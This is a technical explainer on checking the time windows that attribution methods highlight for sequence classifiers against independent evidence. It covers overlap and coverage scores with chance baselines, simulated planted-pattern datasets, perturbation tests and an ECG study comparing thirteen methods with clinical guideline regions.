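# Checking a sequence classifier's highlighted time windows against independent evidence

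## What is being checked and how agreement is measured

A sequence classifier is a model that takes a recording ordered in time, such as a heartbeat trace, a video or an hour of data from a wristband, and gives the whole recording one label. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, defines a recording as an ordered set of observations, each holding one number per sensor channel, and a classifier as a function, learned from labelled examples, that turns a recording into a probability for each possible label. The labels in these examples don't include when the labelled event happened. For example, a neurologist may give the label "tremor" to weeks of movement data in which the hand shook for a few minutes.

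People who rely on such a classifier often want to know which times led to its label. A doctor may want to look at those seconds, and an engineer may want to know whether a loose electrode caused the label. Explanation methods produce a highlight, which is the stretch or stretches of time said to have driven the label. To check a highlight, researchers compare it with a reference, which is timed evidence from outside the classifier, and measure how closely the two agree.

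### Where highlights come from

Theissler and colleagues distinguish explanations applied to a finished model from explanations built into a model. Most attribution methods explain a finished model. They score each time point by its contribution to the model's output, and the highest-scoring points form the highlight.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the value at one time point changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the value itself, by analogy with a linear model, where each input contributes its coefficient times its value. Either score can fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input, where the output equals the input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so both scores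 are zero, although raising the input from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input and adds up the gradients along the straight line from there to the actual recording:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ the value at time point $i$, $x'_i$ the baseline value there, and $\alpha$ the position along the line. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half the line and 0 for the other half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the recording and the baseline.

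Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP reveals the input values one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each value's changes over all possible orders. An exact calculation is infeasible for any recording of realistic length, so the software approximates it.

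Two of these methods can disagree even when neither contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to the input that ended at 1, while the game-theoretic rule splits it evenly between the two. They call a preference for one answer somewhat subjective. So when a highlight doesn't match a reference, the choice of method is always a possible cause.

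Attention weights are the other common source of highlights, and they sit inside the model. They belong to a way of training called multiple-instance learning, in which a collection of segments carries one label for the whole and no segment has a label of its own. In the standard version the collection counts as positive if at least one segment is positive. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed to combine the segments by a weighted average whose weights the model learns:

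$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

For each of the $K$ segments, a neural network computes $h_k$, a short list of numbers that describes segment $k$. The matrix $V$ and the list of numbers $w$ are learned in training along with the rest of the model. The function $\tanh$ squeezes each entry of $Vh_k$ into the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by $w^\top$ gives a single score. Taking the exponential makes the score positive, and dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all segments (indexed by $j$) makes the weights add up to 1. The attention weight $a_k$ sets how much segment $k$ counts in $z$, the summary from which the last part of the model computes the label.

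Suppose a recording has three segments with scores of 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the highlight falls on the first segment. If all three scores were 2, each weight would be a third, the same as if all three were 0. A weight therefore shows only how a segment scored relative to the others in the same recording, and even a healthy person's recording has a top-weighted segment.

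Ilse and colleagues treated the segments as an unordered bag, which suits patches of a microscope slide better than seconds of a recording. Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to time series in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, treating each time point as a segment and adding its position back in. They point out that plain attention weights are the same for every label, so a large weight marks a time point as important without showing which label it supports. In their preferred variant, the model makes a separate prediction at each time point and multiplies it by that point's weight, so a highlight can count for or against a label. Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a prediction at all.

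### Three claims from one window

A classifier might label a 60-second recording of wrist movement "Parkinsonian tremor" and highlight the window from 24 to 30 seconds. People interpret such a highlight in at least three different ways.

- Use: the model relied on these six seconds to reach its label.
- Event: something relevant to the label happened in these six seconds, for instance the hand shook.
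- Cause: what happened is a cause of the condition that the label names.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. If all the patients in the training data wore a sensor that rattled, the model may rely on a rattle at 24 seconds, which makes the use claim true and the event claim false. If the hand did shake then, the event claim is true, but the use claim is still false if the attribution method highlighted the shaking because it was the largest movement in the recording, while the model relied on something subtler. The causal claim is false here even if the other two are true, because the shaking is a symptom of Parkinson's disease, not its cause.

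Each claim also needs its own evidence. A neurologist who watches a video and marks when the hand shook provides evidence about the event. Finding out what the model uses requires experiments on the model. Claims about cause require intervening on patients or already knowing the physiology, and comparing time windows cannot replace either.

A match with the neurologist's marks is only indirect evidence that the model uses the marked regions. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) interpret such matches cautiously in *Beyond Local Inspection*, which compares highlights from heartbeat classifiers with the regions that clinical guidelines single out. A low agreement score, on its own, could mean that the model ignores the region or that the attribution method fails to show that the model uses it. A high score is also inconclusive, because a method can highlight a region that the model does not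 use.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Highlights are plausible to the extent that they match what informed people expect to matter, and faithful to the extent that they match what the model actually used. These standard terms come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg drew the distinction in its now common form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), crediting the terms to earlier papers by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. A follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

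Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human marks should not be used to test faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation reflects how the model works, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. They also argue that a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should show what misled the model, and that comparing the explanation with the correct answer penalises this. They imagine a system that highlights random but meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the punctuation, even though the highlights would not reflect how the model works.

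This position is perhaps a little too strict for recordings. A classifier trained on whole-recording labels never received event times. If its highlights keep landing on events that someone else timed, the information most likely came through the model, provided that the attribution method does not simply follow large signals. Still, agreement with marks is not itself a measure of faithfulness.

Recent papers on time series do not always distinguish agreement with known regions from faithfulness to the model. *TimeSAE* (2026), for example, treats the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each heartbeat, as the "ground-truth explanation" for a classifier of irregular heart rhythms. But a classifier could use the spacing between beats, and a faithful highlight would then fall elsewhere. *AnchorMoE* (2026) reports overlap with planted signals under the heading of faithfulness. Its simulated recordings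 are 128 time steps long and contain 16-step patterns that define the class. In two of the datasets, a weak shift along one whole channel also depends on the class, but the reference leaves it unmarked. A model that used the shift would often be right, and a highlight that accurately showed this would score lower. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) uses clearer terms, with "localisation" for agreement with known regions and "faithfulness" for tests on the model.

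The usual test on the model is the perturbation test, which alters the highlighted part of the input and measures how much the output or the accuracy changes. If the highlight is faithful, deleting it should worsen the prediction and deleting the rest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two standard measures, comprehensiveness (the effect of removing the highlighted part) and sufficiency (the effect of keeping only that part). Frehr and colleagues remove or insert the inputs in order of their scores, in steps from 1 to 99 percent, and plot the output at each step.

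A well-known weakness of perturbation tests is that removing part of a heartbeat produces a signal unlike anything in the training data. The output may then drop because the input is unfamiliar, regardless of what was removed. Gumpfer and colleagues left perturbation out of their study for this reason. One way to avoid this problem is to train a new model on altered recordings. *AnchorMoE* does this by training an evaluator on only the top 20 percent of time steps. The evaluator's accuracy shows how much those steps reveal about the label, but not whether the original model used them.

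In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated artefacts of the altered data from a misbehaving model or attribution method. Researchers have refined their tests since, but the difficulty remains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, states that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

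### When a reference is independent

Comparing the highlighted windows with outside evidence is informative only to the extent that the evidence is independent. Independence requires that the model does not take the evidence as input, that nobody used it to make the labels, and that whoever marked it did so without seeing the highlights.

Data preparation can breach the input condition in ways that are easy to miss. Papadopoulos, Kyritsis and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Parkinsonian Tremor from IMU Data Collected In-The-Wild*, trained a classifier on accelerometer segments from phone calls, with one expert label per person. Before training, they ranked each person's segments by energy between 3 and 7 cycles per second, the band in which Parkinsonian tremor falls, and kept only the highest-ranked ones. This is sensible engineering, but it would spoil any check that used energy in the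 same band as its reference, because every segment the model could highlight had already passed that filter. A video of the hand would avoid this problem because it never enters the model. Expert marks made on the same trace that the classifier receives are an intermediate case. The marks are not an input, but a large spike can lead the expert to mark a window and the attribution method to highlight it.

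An earlier laboratory study that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe illustrates the condition about labels. Five patients moved about in a home-like room while cameras recorded when they shook. The researchers marked two-second windows from the video, grouped the windows into stretches of 30 seconds to 10 minutes, and in one of their two schemes labelled a stretch positive if it contained at least one window with tremor. Comparing a classifier's highlights with those same window marks would show whether it had recovered the labelling rule, which is worth knowing because the model was not given the window marks. The comparison would not show whether the rule was a good one. The guideline regions of Gumpfer and colleagues are less clear-cut. Two cardiologists set their boundaries from published criteria, separately from the labels, but the labels are diagnostic statements about the same traces,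 and the people who made them presumably used much the same criteria.

Blinding the expert to the highlights is the easiest condition to meet and probably the easiest to forget. An expert who can see the highlights will look there first and, in a noisy recording, may well find something. Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even specialists trust explanations too much. The expert should therefore finish marking before anybody runs the attribution method, or at least not see the method's output while marking.

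### Measuring the overlap

In the 60-second recording, the neurologist watches the video and marks shaking from 20 to 26 seconds. The highlight runs from 24 to 30 seconds, so the two intervals overlap for 2 seconds, from 24 to 26.

Precision is the share of the highlight that falls inside the marked event, here 2 seconds of 6, or 1/3. Recall is the share of the event that the highlight covers, which is also 1/3 here, but only because the highlight and the event both last 6 seconds. A highlight over the entire minute would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.1. Intersection over union penalizes such an overlong highlight because it divides the overlap by the total time that the highlight and the event cover together. For the 6-second highlight, that total is the 10 seconds from 20 to 30, so the result is 2/10, or 0.2.

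All of these treat the highlight as a block with sharp edges, whereas attribution methods produce a score at every time point and somebody has to choose the cut-off. Coverage avoids the choice. It is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the reference stretch:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\sum_t M_t R_t}{\sum_t R_t}$$

$R_t$ is the attribution at time point $t$, and $M_t$ is 1 inside the event and 0 outside. Gumpfer and colleagues count only positive attribution, which supports the label, and sum it over all heartbeats and channels before dividing. If the attribution in the tremor example is spread evenly from 24 to 30 seconds and is zero elsewhere, coverage is 1/3, the same as precision. If four fifths of it falls between 24 and 26 seconds, coverage rises to 0.8 while intersection over union stays at 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same measure for photographs,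 as the percentage of attribution inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They note as a limitation that the surroundings, such as the leaf a butterfly sits on, may also help the model.

Another way to avoid a fixed cut-off is to rank the time points by score and keep as many as the reference contains. Frehr and colleagues report the precision of that selection and precision averaged over all possible cut-offs. When events are brief, some studies instead count a highlight as a hit if it falls within an allowed timing error of the event, called a tolerance window.

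### Why each score needs a chance level

Whether a precision of 1/3 is poor or a coverage of 35 percent is moderate depends on the chance level, which is the agreement expected from highlights placed without regard to the reference. For the tremor example, the chance levels in the table follow from simple geometry if a 6-second highlight is equally likely to fall anywhere in the minute and, for coverage, if attribution is spread evenly over the whole recording.

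| Measure | Calculation | Example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | overlap ÷ length of highlight | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Recall | overlap ÷ length of event | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Intersection over union | overlap ÷ time in either stretch | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Coverage | attribution inside event ÷ all attribution | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The highlight's precision is about three times what chance would give. But a random highlight overlaps the event by 2 seconds or more about 15 percent of the time, so a single recording is weak evidence, and only a set of recordings can show that the agreement is more than luck.

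The chance level also moves with the material. For precision and coverage it grows with the share of the recording that the event takes up, and for recall with the length of the highlight. In the heartbeat study of Gumpfer and colleagues, random attribution already reached a coverage of 38.1 percent for ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) and 31.9 percent for right bundle branch block, a conduction fault, because the guideline regions fill different fractions of the beat. They therefore rescale:

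$$\text{Normalised coverage} = \frac{\text{coverage} - \text{chance}}{100 - \text{chance}} \times 100$$

A score of zero now means chance, and 100 means that all attribution lies inside the region. The plain gradient's coverage of 32.8 percent for ischaemia becomes −8.6, which is worse than scattering the scores at random. In the tremor example, a coverage of 33.3 percent against a chance level of 10 percent becomes about 26.

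Perturbation tests also need a random baseline, since deleting any part of an input tends to change the output somewhat. Early and colleagues score theirs relative to random deletion, so a negative score means worse than random. *NVExplain* (2026), which deals with forecasts rather than labels, reports the share of forecast steps that pass a perturbation test. Random highlights passed between 7.4 and 17.3 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Highlights taken from attention did slightly worse than random ones on two of the four datasets.

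Random placement is an easy baseline to beat, because neither events nor highlights fall evenly over a recording. Early and colleagues found that padding the ends of their series with zeros, a routine step in such networks, shifted the highlights towards the start and the end. If the events also cluster at the start, perhaps because people are restless when a session begins, such highlights would beat a uniform chance level even if the classifier had not detected the events. Comparing each reference with highlights from other recordings would reveal the problem, since those highlights would score nearly as well. As a different safeguard, Gumpfer and colleagues scored the raw signal, with no model involved, as if it were a highlight. For right bundle branch block, its coverage was 60.7 percent, almost twice the random figure.

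## Simulated recordings in which the position of the signal is known

Simulated recordings provide the most exact reference. A program places a pattern in each recording at a chosen time, so the researcher knows to the time step where a highlight should fall. Real datasets rarely specify where the signal is, so many comparisons of attribution methods start with simulated ones.

### Planting a pattern

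*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), a software package for generating such data, builds each recording as a sum:

$$x = n + f$$

The background $n$ covers the whole recording and may be random noise, a random walk or a repeating seasonal curve. The pattern $f$ depends on the class and is zero outside one window. In the package's worked example, one class contains a smooth bump and the other a burst of oscillation, each lasting 30 of 100 time steps. The package stores the window as a row of ones and zeros, which serves as the reference.

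The researcher trains a classifier on recordings labelled only by class, runs an attribution method on new recordings, and compares the scores with the stored windows. One of the package's measures, relevance mass accuracy, is the same as coverage. The crudest measure, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scoring time step lies inside the window. Varying the window's position at random helps, because otherwise a model can learn the position along with the pattern, and an attribution method that always scores the middle of a recording highest can do well by luck.

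A planted window records where the program put the difference between the classes, but the trained model may not use that difference. The usual argument is that if the pattern is the only difference and the model is accurate, the model probably relies on the pattern. Baer points out that this argument fails if the program accidentally leaves other traces of the class.

A simulation can easily leave such traces. Suppose both classes contain a rise of 2 units in noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the rise lasts 60 of 150 steps in one class and 30 in the other. The rise increases the recording's average by 0.8 in the first class and 0.4 in the second. Researchers often standardise each recording by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The background then averages about −0.57 in the first class and −0.31 in the second. A model could now tell the classes apart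 from the background alone, and a highlight that correctly showed what the model used would fall outside the window containing the rise.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports the broader criticism that a fixed reference does not depend on the model, so two classifiers that solve the task in different ways are judged against the same reference.

### MILLET and simulated web traffic

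Early and colleagues tested their multiple-instance models (MILLET) on simulated website traffic. Each recording covers a week in 1,008 ten-minute steps, with daily and weekly rhythms. One of the ten classes is plain traffic, and the other nine each contain a planted disturbance, such as extra noise, a drop to nearly zero or a stretch played backwards. In eight of those nine classes, the disturbance occupies a random window lasting from six hours to two days. In the ninth, it consists of isolated spikes. The training and test sets each hold 50 recordings per class.

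To score a highlight, they rank the time steps by importance and look at the top $n$, where $n$ is the number of planted steps:

$$\text{NDCG@}n = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

Here $r_j$ is 1 if the step at rank $j$ is planted and 0 otherwise. The logarithm gives early ranks more weight. With three planted steps, hits at ranks 1 and 3 score 0.70, while hits at ranks 2 and 3 score 0.53.

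Averaged over three network designs, MILLET scored 0.612. Class activation mapping, which calculates the importance of each time step from the weights of an ordinary network, scored 0.607, and SHAP scored 0.266. The gap between the first two is too small to mean much, especially since MILLET's average uses the best of four variants for each network. On InceptionTime, the most accurate of the three designs, class activation mapping scored 0.707, MILLET 0.704 and plain attention weights 0.420.

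Early and colleagues attribute the narrow loss on InceptionTime to sparse highlights. For the cut-off class, the model mainly marked the start and end of the flat stretch. Those may be all a classifier needs, but the reference also includes every step in between, so the highlight scores lower. The backwards stretch raises a similar difficulty, since reversing a window leaves its midpoint nearly unchanged.

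SHAP located the disturbances better than chance, since a random ranking would score roughly 0.14 to 0.16 given the lengths of the planted windows. Yet it averaged −0.69 on the perturbation test, which is worse than deleting steps at random.

A model can also locate the signal correctly but mislabel the recording. The best MILLET model classified 94 percent of the test recordings correctly, but only 76 percent of those with a planted peak. It misclassified most of the rest as plain traffic, though in some of these recordings it still located support for "peak" in the right place.

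### Checking a perturbation score against planted truth

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2023), in *Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification*, used planted patterns to check a perturbation score. Their method for ranking explanations, AMEE, trains several accurate classifiers as referees. It replaces the time steps that an explanation scores highest, then progressively more of the recording, and measures how far the referees' accuracy falls. It uses four kinds of replacement, two based on averages and two on random noise. AMEE then averages the results and rescales them into a figure called explanation power, which is 0 for the worst explanation in the comparison and 1 for the best.

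The referees need not include the classifier that produced the explanation, so explanation power measures how much class information the highlighted steps hold for classifiers in general. This is slightly different from measuring how faithful the explanation is to one model.

Nguyen and colleagues used ten simulated datasets with recordings of 50 steps. The simulation added 1 to the values in a window for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The window covered 30 or 10 percent of the recording. After cutting each highlight off at half its maximum, they compared explanation power with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows some of the results for an easy and a hard dataset, both with the 30 percent window.

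| Explanation | Easy: power | Easy: F1 | Hard: power | Hard: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted window itself | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights of a linear classifier | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Random | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

They describe the agreement as high, which is true on the easy dataset, where the rank correlation between the two scores works out at about 0.95 over all ten explanations. On the hard dataset it is only about 0.5, and three explanations that clearly beat random on power fall below random on F1. Some of this gap may come from the cut-off, because a highlight with a few tall peaks loses every step below half their height. But a user with real data would have no F1 score, and so no way to notice the disagreement.

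AMEE was more reliable when it pooled different kinds of replacement. On the hardest dataset, it could rank the planted window itself sixth when it used only one kind, but it ranked the window first when it used all four.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried AMEE on real recordings of the counter-movement jump, an exercise in which a person dips before jumping. The classes are a normal jump, a jump with bent knees and a jump with a stumbled landing. According to the experts who recorded the data, the middle of the recording matters for the first two classes and the end matters for the stumble. Bent knees produce a hump in the middle, where a normal jump is flat.

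The three explanations that AMEE ranked highest, all built on the same classifier, highlighted the regions the experts had named. Integrated Gradients ranked last, below the random explanation, and highlighted other parts. This is encouraging but imprecise evidence, since the experts named only approximate regions for each class and the comparison rests on plots of example jumps. Relying on a single referee can also be misleading, because on the same data a neural network with 92 percent accuracy, used alone, ranked the random explanation best.

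### When the two kinds of score disagree

Two years later, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score for each recording. The group had earlier found that an attribution method could get a good perturbation score on one class and a poor one on another in the same dataset. Because they didn't know the signal's position in those recordings, they couldn't tell whether the difference came from the attribution method or the score.

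Each simulated recording has 150 steps of random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and one pattern at a random position. The pattern has one of four shapes: a level shift, a bell-shaped pulse, a sine wave that repeats every 10 steps, or a ramp that climbs from zero. Both classes in a dataset contain the same shape. In four datasets the classes differ in the pattern's height (1 or 2, always over 60 steps), and in the other four in its length (30 or 60 steps, always with height 2). Below, the weak class is the one with the lower or shorter pattern, and the strong class is the other.

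For each of the eight datasets, they trained two standard networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 recordings. Accuracy was at least 90 percent in every case except InceptionTime on pulses of different heights, where it was 72 percent. They then explained the classifications of 300 test recordings using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, which blanks out parts of the input and measures how the output changes.

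Each explanation received two scores. The known-position score is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all cut-offs, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The degradation score comes from a perturbation test that replaces steps one at a time, with zeros or with noise, until it has replaced as many as the pattern contains:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p^{\text{low}}_i - p^{\text{high}}_i\right)$$

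Here $p^{\text{high}}_i$ is the model's probability for the class after replacing the $i$ steps with the highest attribution, $p^{\text{low}}_i$ is the probability after replacing the $i$ steps with the lowest, and $m$ is the number of replacements. A positive score means that replacing the highest-attribution steps lowers the probability more than replacing the lowest-attribution steps.

The known-position score was higher for the strong class than for the weak class in seven of the eight datasets. It was more than twice as high for sine waves of different heights and for pulses of different lengths. The degradation score was better for the weak class in six of the eight datasets. The two scores were nearly unrelated across recordings, with average rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

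Results for feature occlusion on sine waves of different heights, with zeros as the replacement, show the size of the disagreement:

| Network | Class | Known-position score | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | weak | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | strong | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| InceptionTime | weak | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| InceptionTime | strong | 0.68 | 0.43 |

For ResNet, the two scores rank the classes in opposite orders. For InceptionTime, the known-position score is three times as high for one class as for the other, while the degradation score is nearly the same for both. So the contradiction depends partly on the network, which is not visible in the averages over both networks.

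### Why they can disagree

One possible reason is that a model may recognise a class by what is missing. For example, a classifier might add up all the values in a recording and answer "strong" if the total exceeds 2 and "weak" otherwise. Suppose a weak recording has three planted steps of 1, two chance dips of −1 in the background, and zeros elsewhere. Its total is 1, so the classifier answers "weak".

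Replacing the two dips with zeros raises the total to 3 and changes the answer to "strong", so the dips keep this recording in the weak class. Replacing the planted steps with zeros lowers the total to −2 and leaves the answer at "weak". A highlight on the dips is faithful and does well on the perturbation test, even though it does not overlap the planted window. A highlight on the planted pattern would match the reference perfectly but fail the perturbation test.

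This would produce the low known-position score and high degradation score that Baer and colleagues found for the weak class, although they did not establish that their networks work this way. If a network instead predicted "weak" whenever it detected no strong pattern, and replacing steps could never create one, no replacement would change the prediction, and the degradation score for the weak class would be near zero, unlike the high score they found.

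The strong class may have low degradation scores because its pattern is redundant. Removing 10 steps from a tall 60-step pattern leaves most of it in place, so the model's confidence may stay high for most of the test. A weak pattern of height 1 barely stands out from noise with a standard deviation of 1, which makes it harder to locate with any method that scores single time steps.

The reference window also includes steps where the signal is barely visible. The bell-shaped pulse is above half its height for only about 39 percent of its window and falls to about 1 percent of its height at the edges. A highlight that covered only the visible hump would therefore lose recall. For level shifts, both scores were relatively low, and Baer and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods concentrated on the moments of change rather than on the flat stretch between them.

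They rightly conclude that researchers should interpret perturbation scores with care, because such scores may not show whether a highlight has found the feature that separates the classes. But their results do not make the known-position score a better guide to the model. In the example with the dips, the perturbation test led to the correct conclusion about the model, while the planted window led to the wrong one.

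### Later work on the scores

How evidence is removed can determine a method's perturbation score. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scores its own explanation method and twelve others by how well the importance given to each part of a recording predicts the change in output when that part is removed. On 30 simulated recordings, its own method scored 0.872 when a generator filled the gap with a realistic stretch of signal, and −0.184 with a cruder filling. Integrated Gradients scored −0.288 with the realistic filling and 0.568 with the cruder one. *GRAIL* compares this to teaching to the test, because methods score better when they remove evidence in the same way as the scoring procedure, and it therefore reports both versions.

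Evaluation methods also differ in less visible choices, such as how they treat negative attributions and where they get replacement values. Turbé and colleagues (2023) introduced the evaluation method InterpretTime, together with a simulated dataset of adjustable complexity, in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. InterpretTime ignores time steps with negative attribution and draws its replacement values from a chosen distribution. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) contrasts it with a score that ranks steps by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, and takes the replacement values from a recording of the opposite class. In the example with the dips, either choice could change which steps count as important.

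*Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024), a follow-up to InterpretTime, recommends plotting how the drop in the model's output varies across recordings, because a dataset average can hide recordings on which a method fails. The results of Baer and colleagues support doing the same for each class.

### What simulation leaves out

A planted window starts and stops at an exact time step. Tremor often builds up and fades, and two neurologists who watch the same video may mark its start a second or more apart. For a short event, a difference of one second can change whether a highlight counts as a match.

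Real recordings can also contain several signs of the same condition. If either of two signs is enough for the label, a model may learn only one of them, and a faithful highlight will then score lower against a reference that marks both. Baer and colleagues planted a single pattern in one channel, and list more complex patterns as an open question.

The informative difference may be a rhythm that runs through the whole recording, in which case no time window is the right answer. Frehr and colleagues therefore explain classifiers by frequency as well as by time. On simulated data, where they could check the result against known positions, their method was precise and less likely than the alternatives to highlight irrelevant features. On two real datasets they had to rely on other criteria, such as faithfulness and simplicity, and no method was best on all of them.

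## Heartbeat classifiers compared with clinical guidelines and cardiologists' marks

Real recordings contain no planted signal, so the highlighted windows have to be checked against another reference. Heart recordings suit this check because cardiology has written rules about which part of a heartbeat indicates which condition. Even so, many cardiology studies skip it. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review by Salih and colleagues in which 43 percent of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11 percent involved clinicians in judging them.

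### The parts of a heartbeat

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard ECG has 12 channels, called leads, which show the same beat from different angles. Six of them, V1 to V6, come from electrodes on the chest.

Each normal beat produces the same sequence of waves. The P wave is a small bump that appears when the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex is a sharp spike that follows when the lower chambers activate, and its upward point is the R peak. The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the lower chambers recover. Between these waves, the trace stays close to zero. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the ST segment runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave.

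Gumpfer and colleagues chose four conditions for which guidelines name a part of this sequence:

| Condition | What is wrong | What the guidelines look for | Reference region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | Signals pass slowly, or not at all, from the upper to the lower chambers | PR interval longer than 200 milliseconds | PR interval |
| Ischaemia | The heart muscle receives too little blood | ST segment raised or lowered, usually judged in V1 to V6 | ST segment |
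| Right bundle branch block | Signals are slow to reach the right lower chamber | QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds, M-shaped in V1 and V2 | QRS complex |
| Left bundle branch block | Signals are slow to reach the left lower chamber | QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds, with a broad, notched R peak in V5 and V6 | QRS complex |

The choice makes the test harder to pass by luck. The QRS complex is the tallest part of the trace, while the PR interval and the ST segment are mostly flat. An attribution method that just highlights the tallest part of the trace will do well on the two bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two conditions.

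### Thirteen methods on the same four classifiers

The recordings came from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ten-second ECGs with diagnostic labels. For each condition, Gumpfer and colleagues trained a separate neural network to tell recordings with that condition from all the others. The networks reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 to 0.99 on the 30 percent of recordings they held back for testing. This area is the probability that a network scores a random recording with the condition higher than a random one without it.

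They then applied 13 gradient-based attribution methods to the recordings in which a network had correctly detected the condition. From each recording they cut two complete heartbeats and stretched or squeezed each to 500 time steps, so that the same position corresponded to roughly the same part of every beat. They scaled the positive attribution to between 0 and 1, dropped values below 0.05 as noise, and pooled the rest over all beats and leads.

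Pooling the highlights over all the beats shows whether the method or the network consistently misses the ST segment. A single highlight cannot show this, because the recording may be unusual.

Two cardiologists set the boundaries of each reference region, or mask, on the 500-step beat and checked them against typical beats from the test recordings. The masks specify only time, so attribution at the right moment counts even if it falls in a lead that a cardiologist would ignore for that condition. The two bundle branch blocks share one mask because both appear in the QRS complex and differ only in its shape and in the leads involved. A method that always marked the whole QRS complex would score perfectly on both without distinguishing between them.

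### Ischaemia separates the methods

Gumpfer and colleagues compare the methods by normalised coverage, which is rescaled so that zero means chance. For ischaemia, random attribution puts 38.1 percent of its total in the ST segment. The best method put 63.8 percent there, which gives (0.638 − 0.381) / (1 − 0.381), or 41.5 percent of the way from chance to a perfect score. The worst put 4.6 percent there, which gives (0.046 − 0.381) / 0.619, or about −54 percent, close to the minimum of −62 percent for a method that puts nothing there.

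Both methods are variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The better variant adds SIGN, which uses only the sign of the input value. The table gives normalised coverage in percent for seven of the 13 methods, along with the average correlation between attribution and the height of the signal.

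| Method | Correlation with height | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7 | 41.5 | 80.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradient times SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7 | 22.8 | 60.4 | 50.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7 | 15.5 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4 | −8.6 | 53.1 | 55.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0 | −14.6 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
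| DeepSHAP (a fast version of SHAP) | 0.32 | 36.9 | −37.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 24.9 | −54.0 | 95.6 | 91.0 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition, and eight of those nine scored worst on ischaemia. Some fell only slightly below chance, such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the recording and had a worst score of −2.9. Gradient times input and the three methods that use SIGN stayed above chance on every condition.

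An average over the four conditions hides most of this. DeepSHAP ranks sixth by its average score and twelfth by its worst. Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by the worst score, reasoning that a hospital would choose one method and use it for every patient, whatever their condition. That is a sensible rule, but the worst score is taken over only four conditions, none of which depends on the rhythm across several beats.

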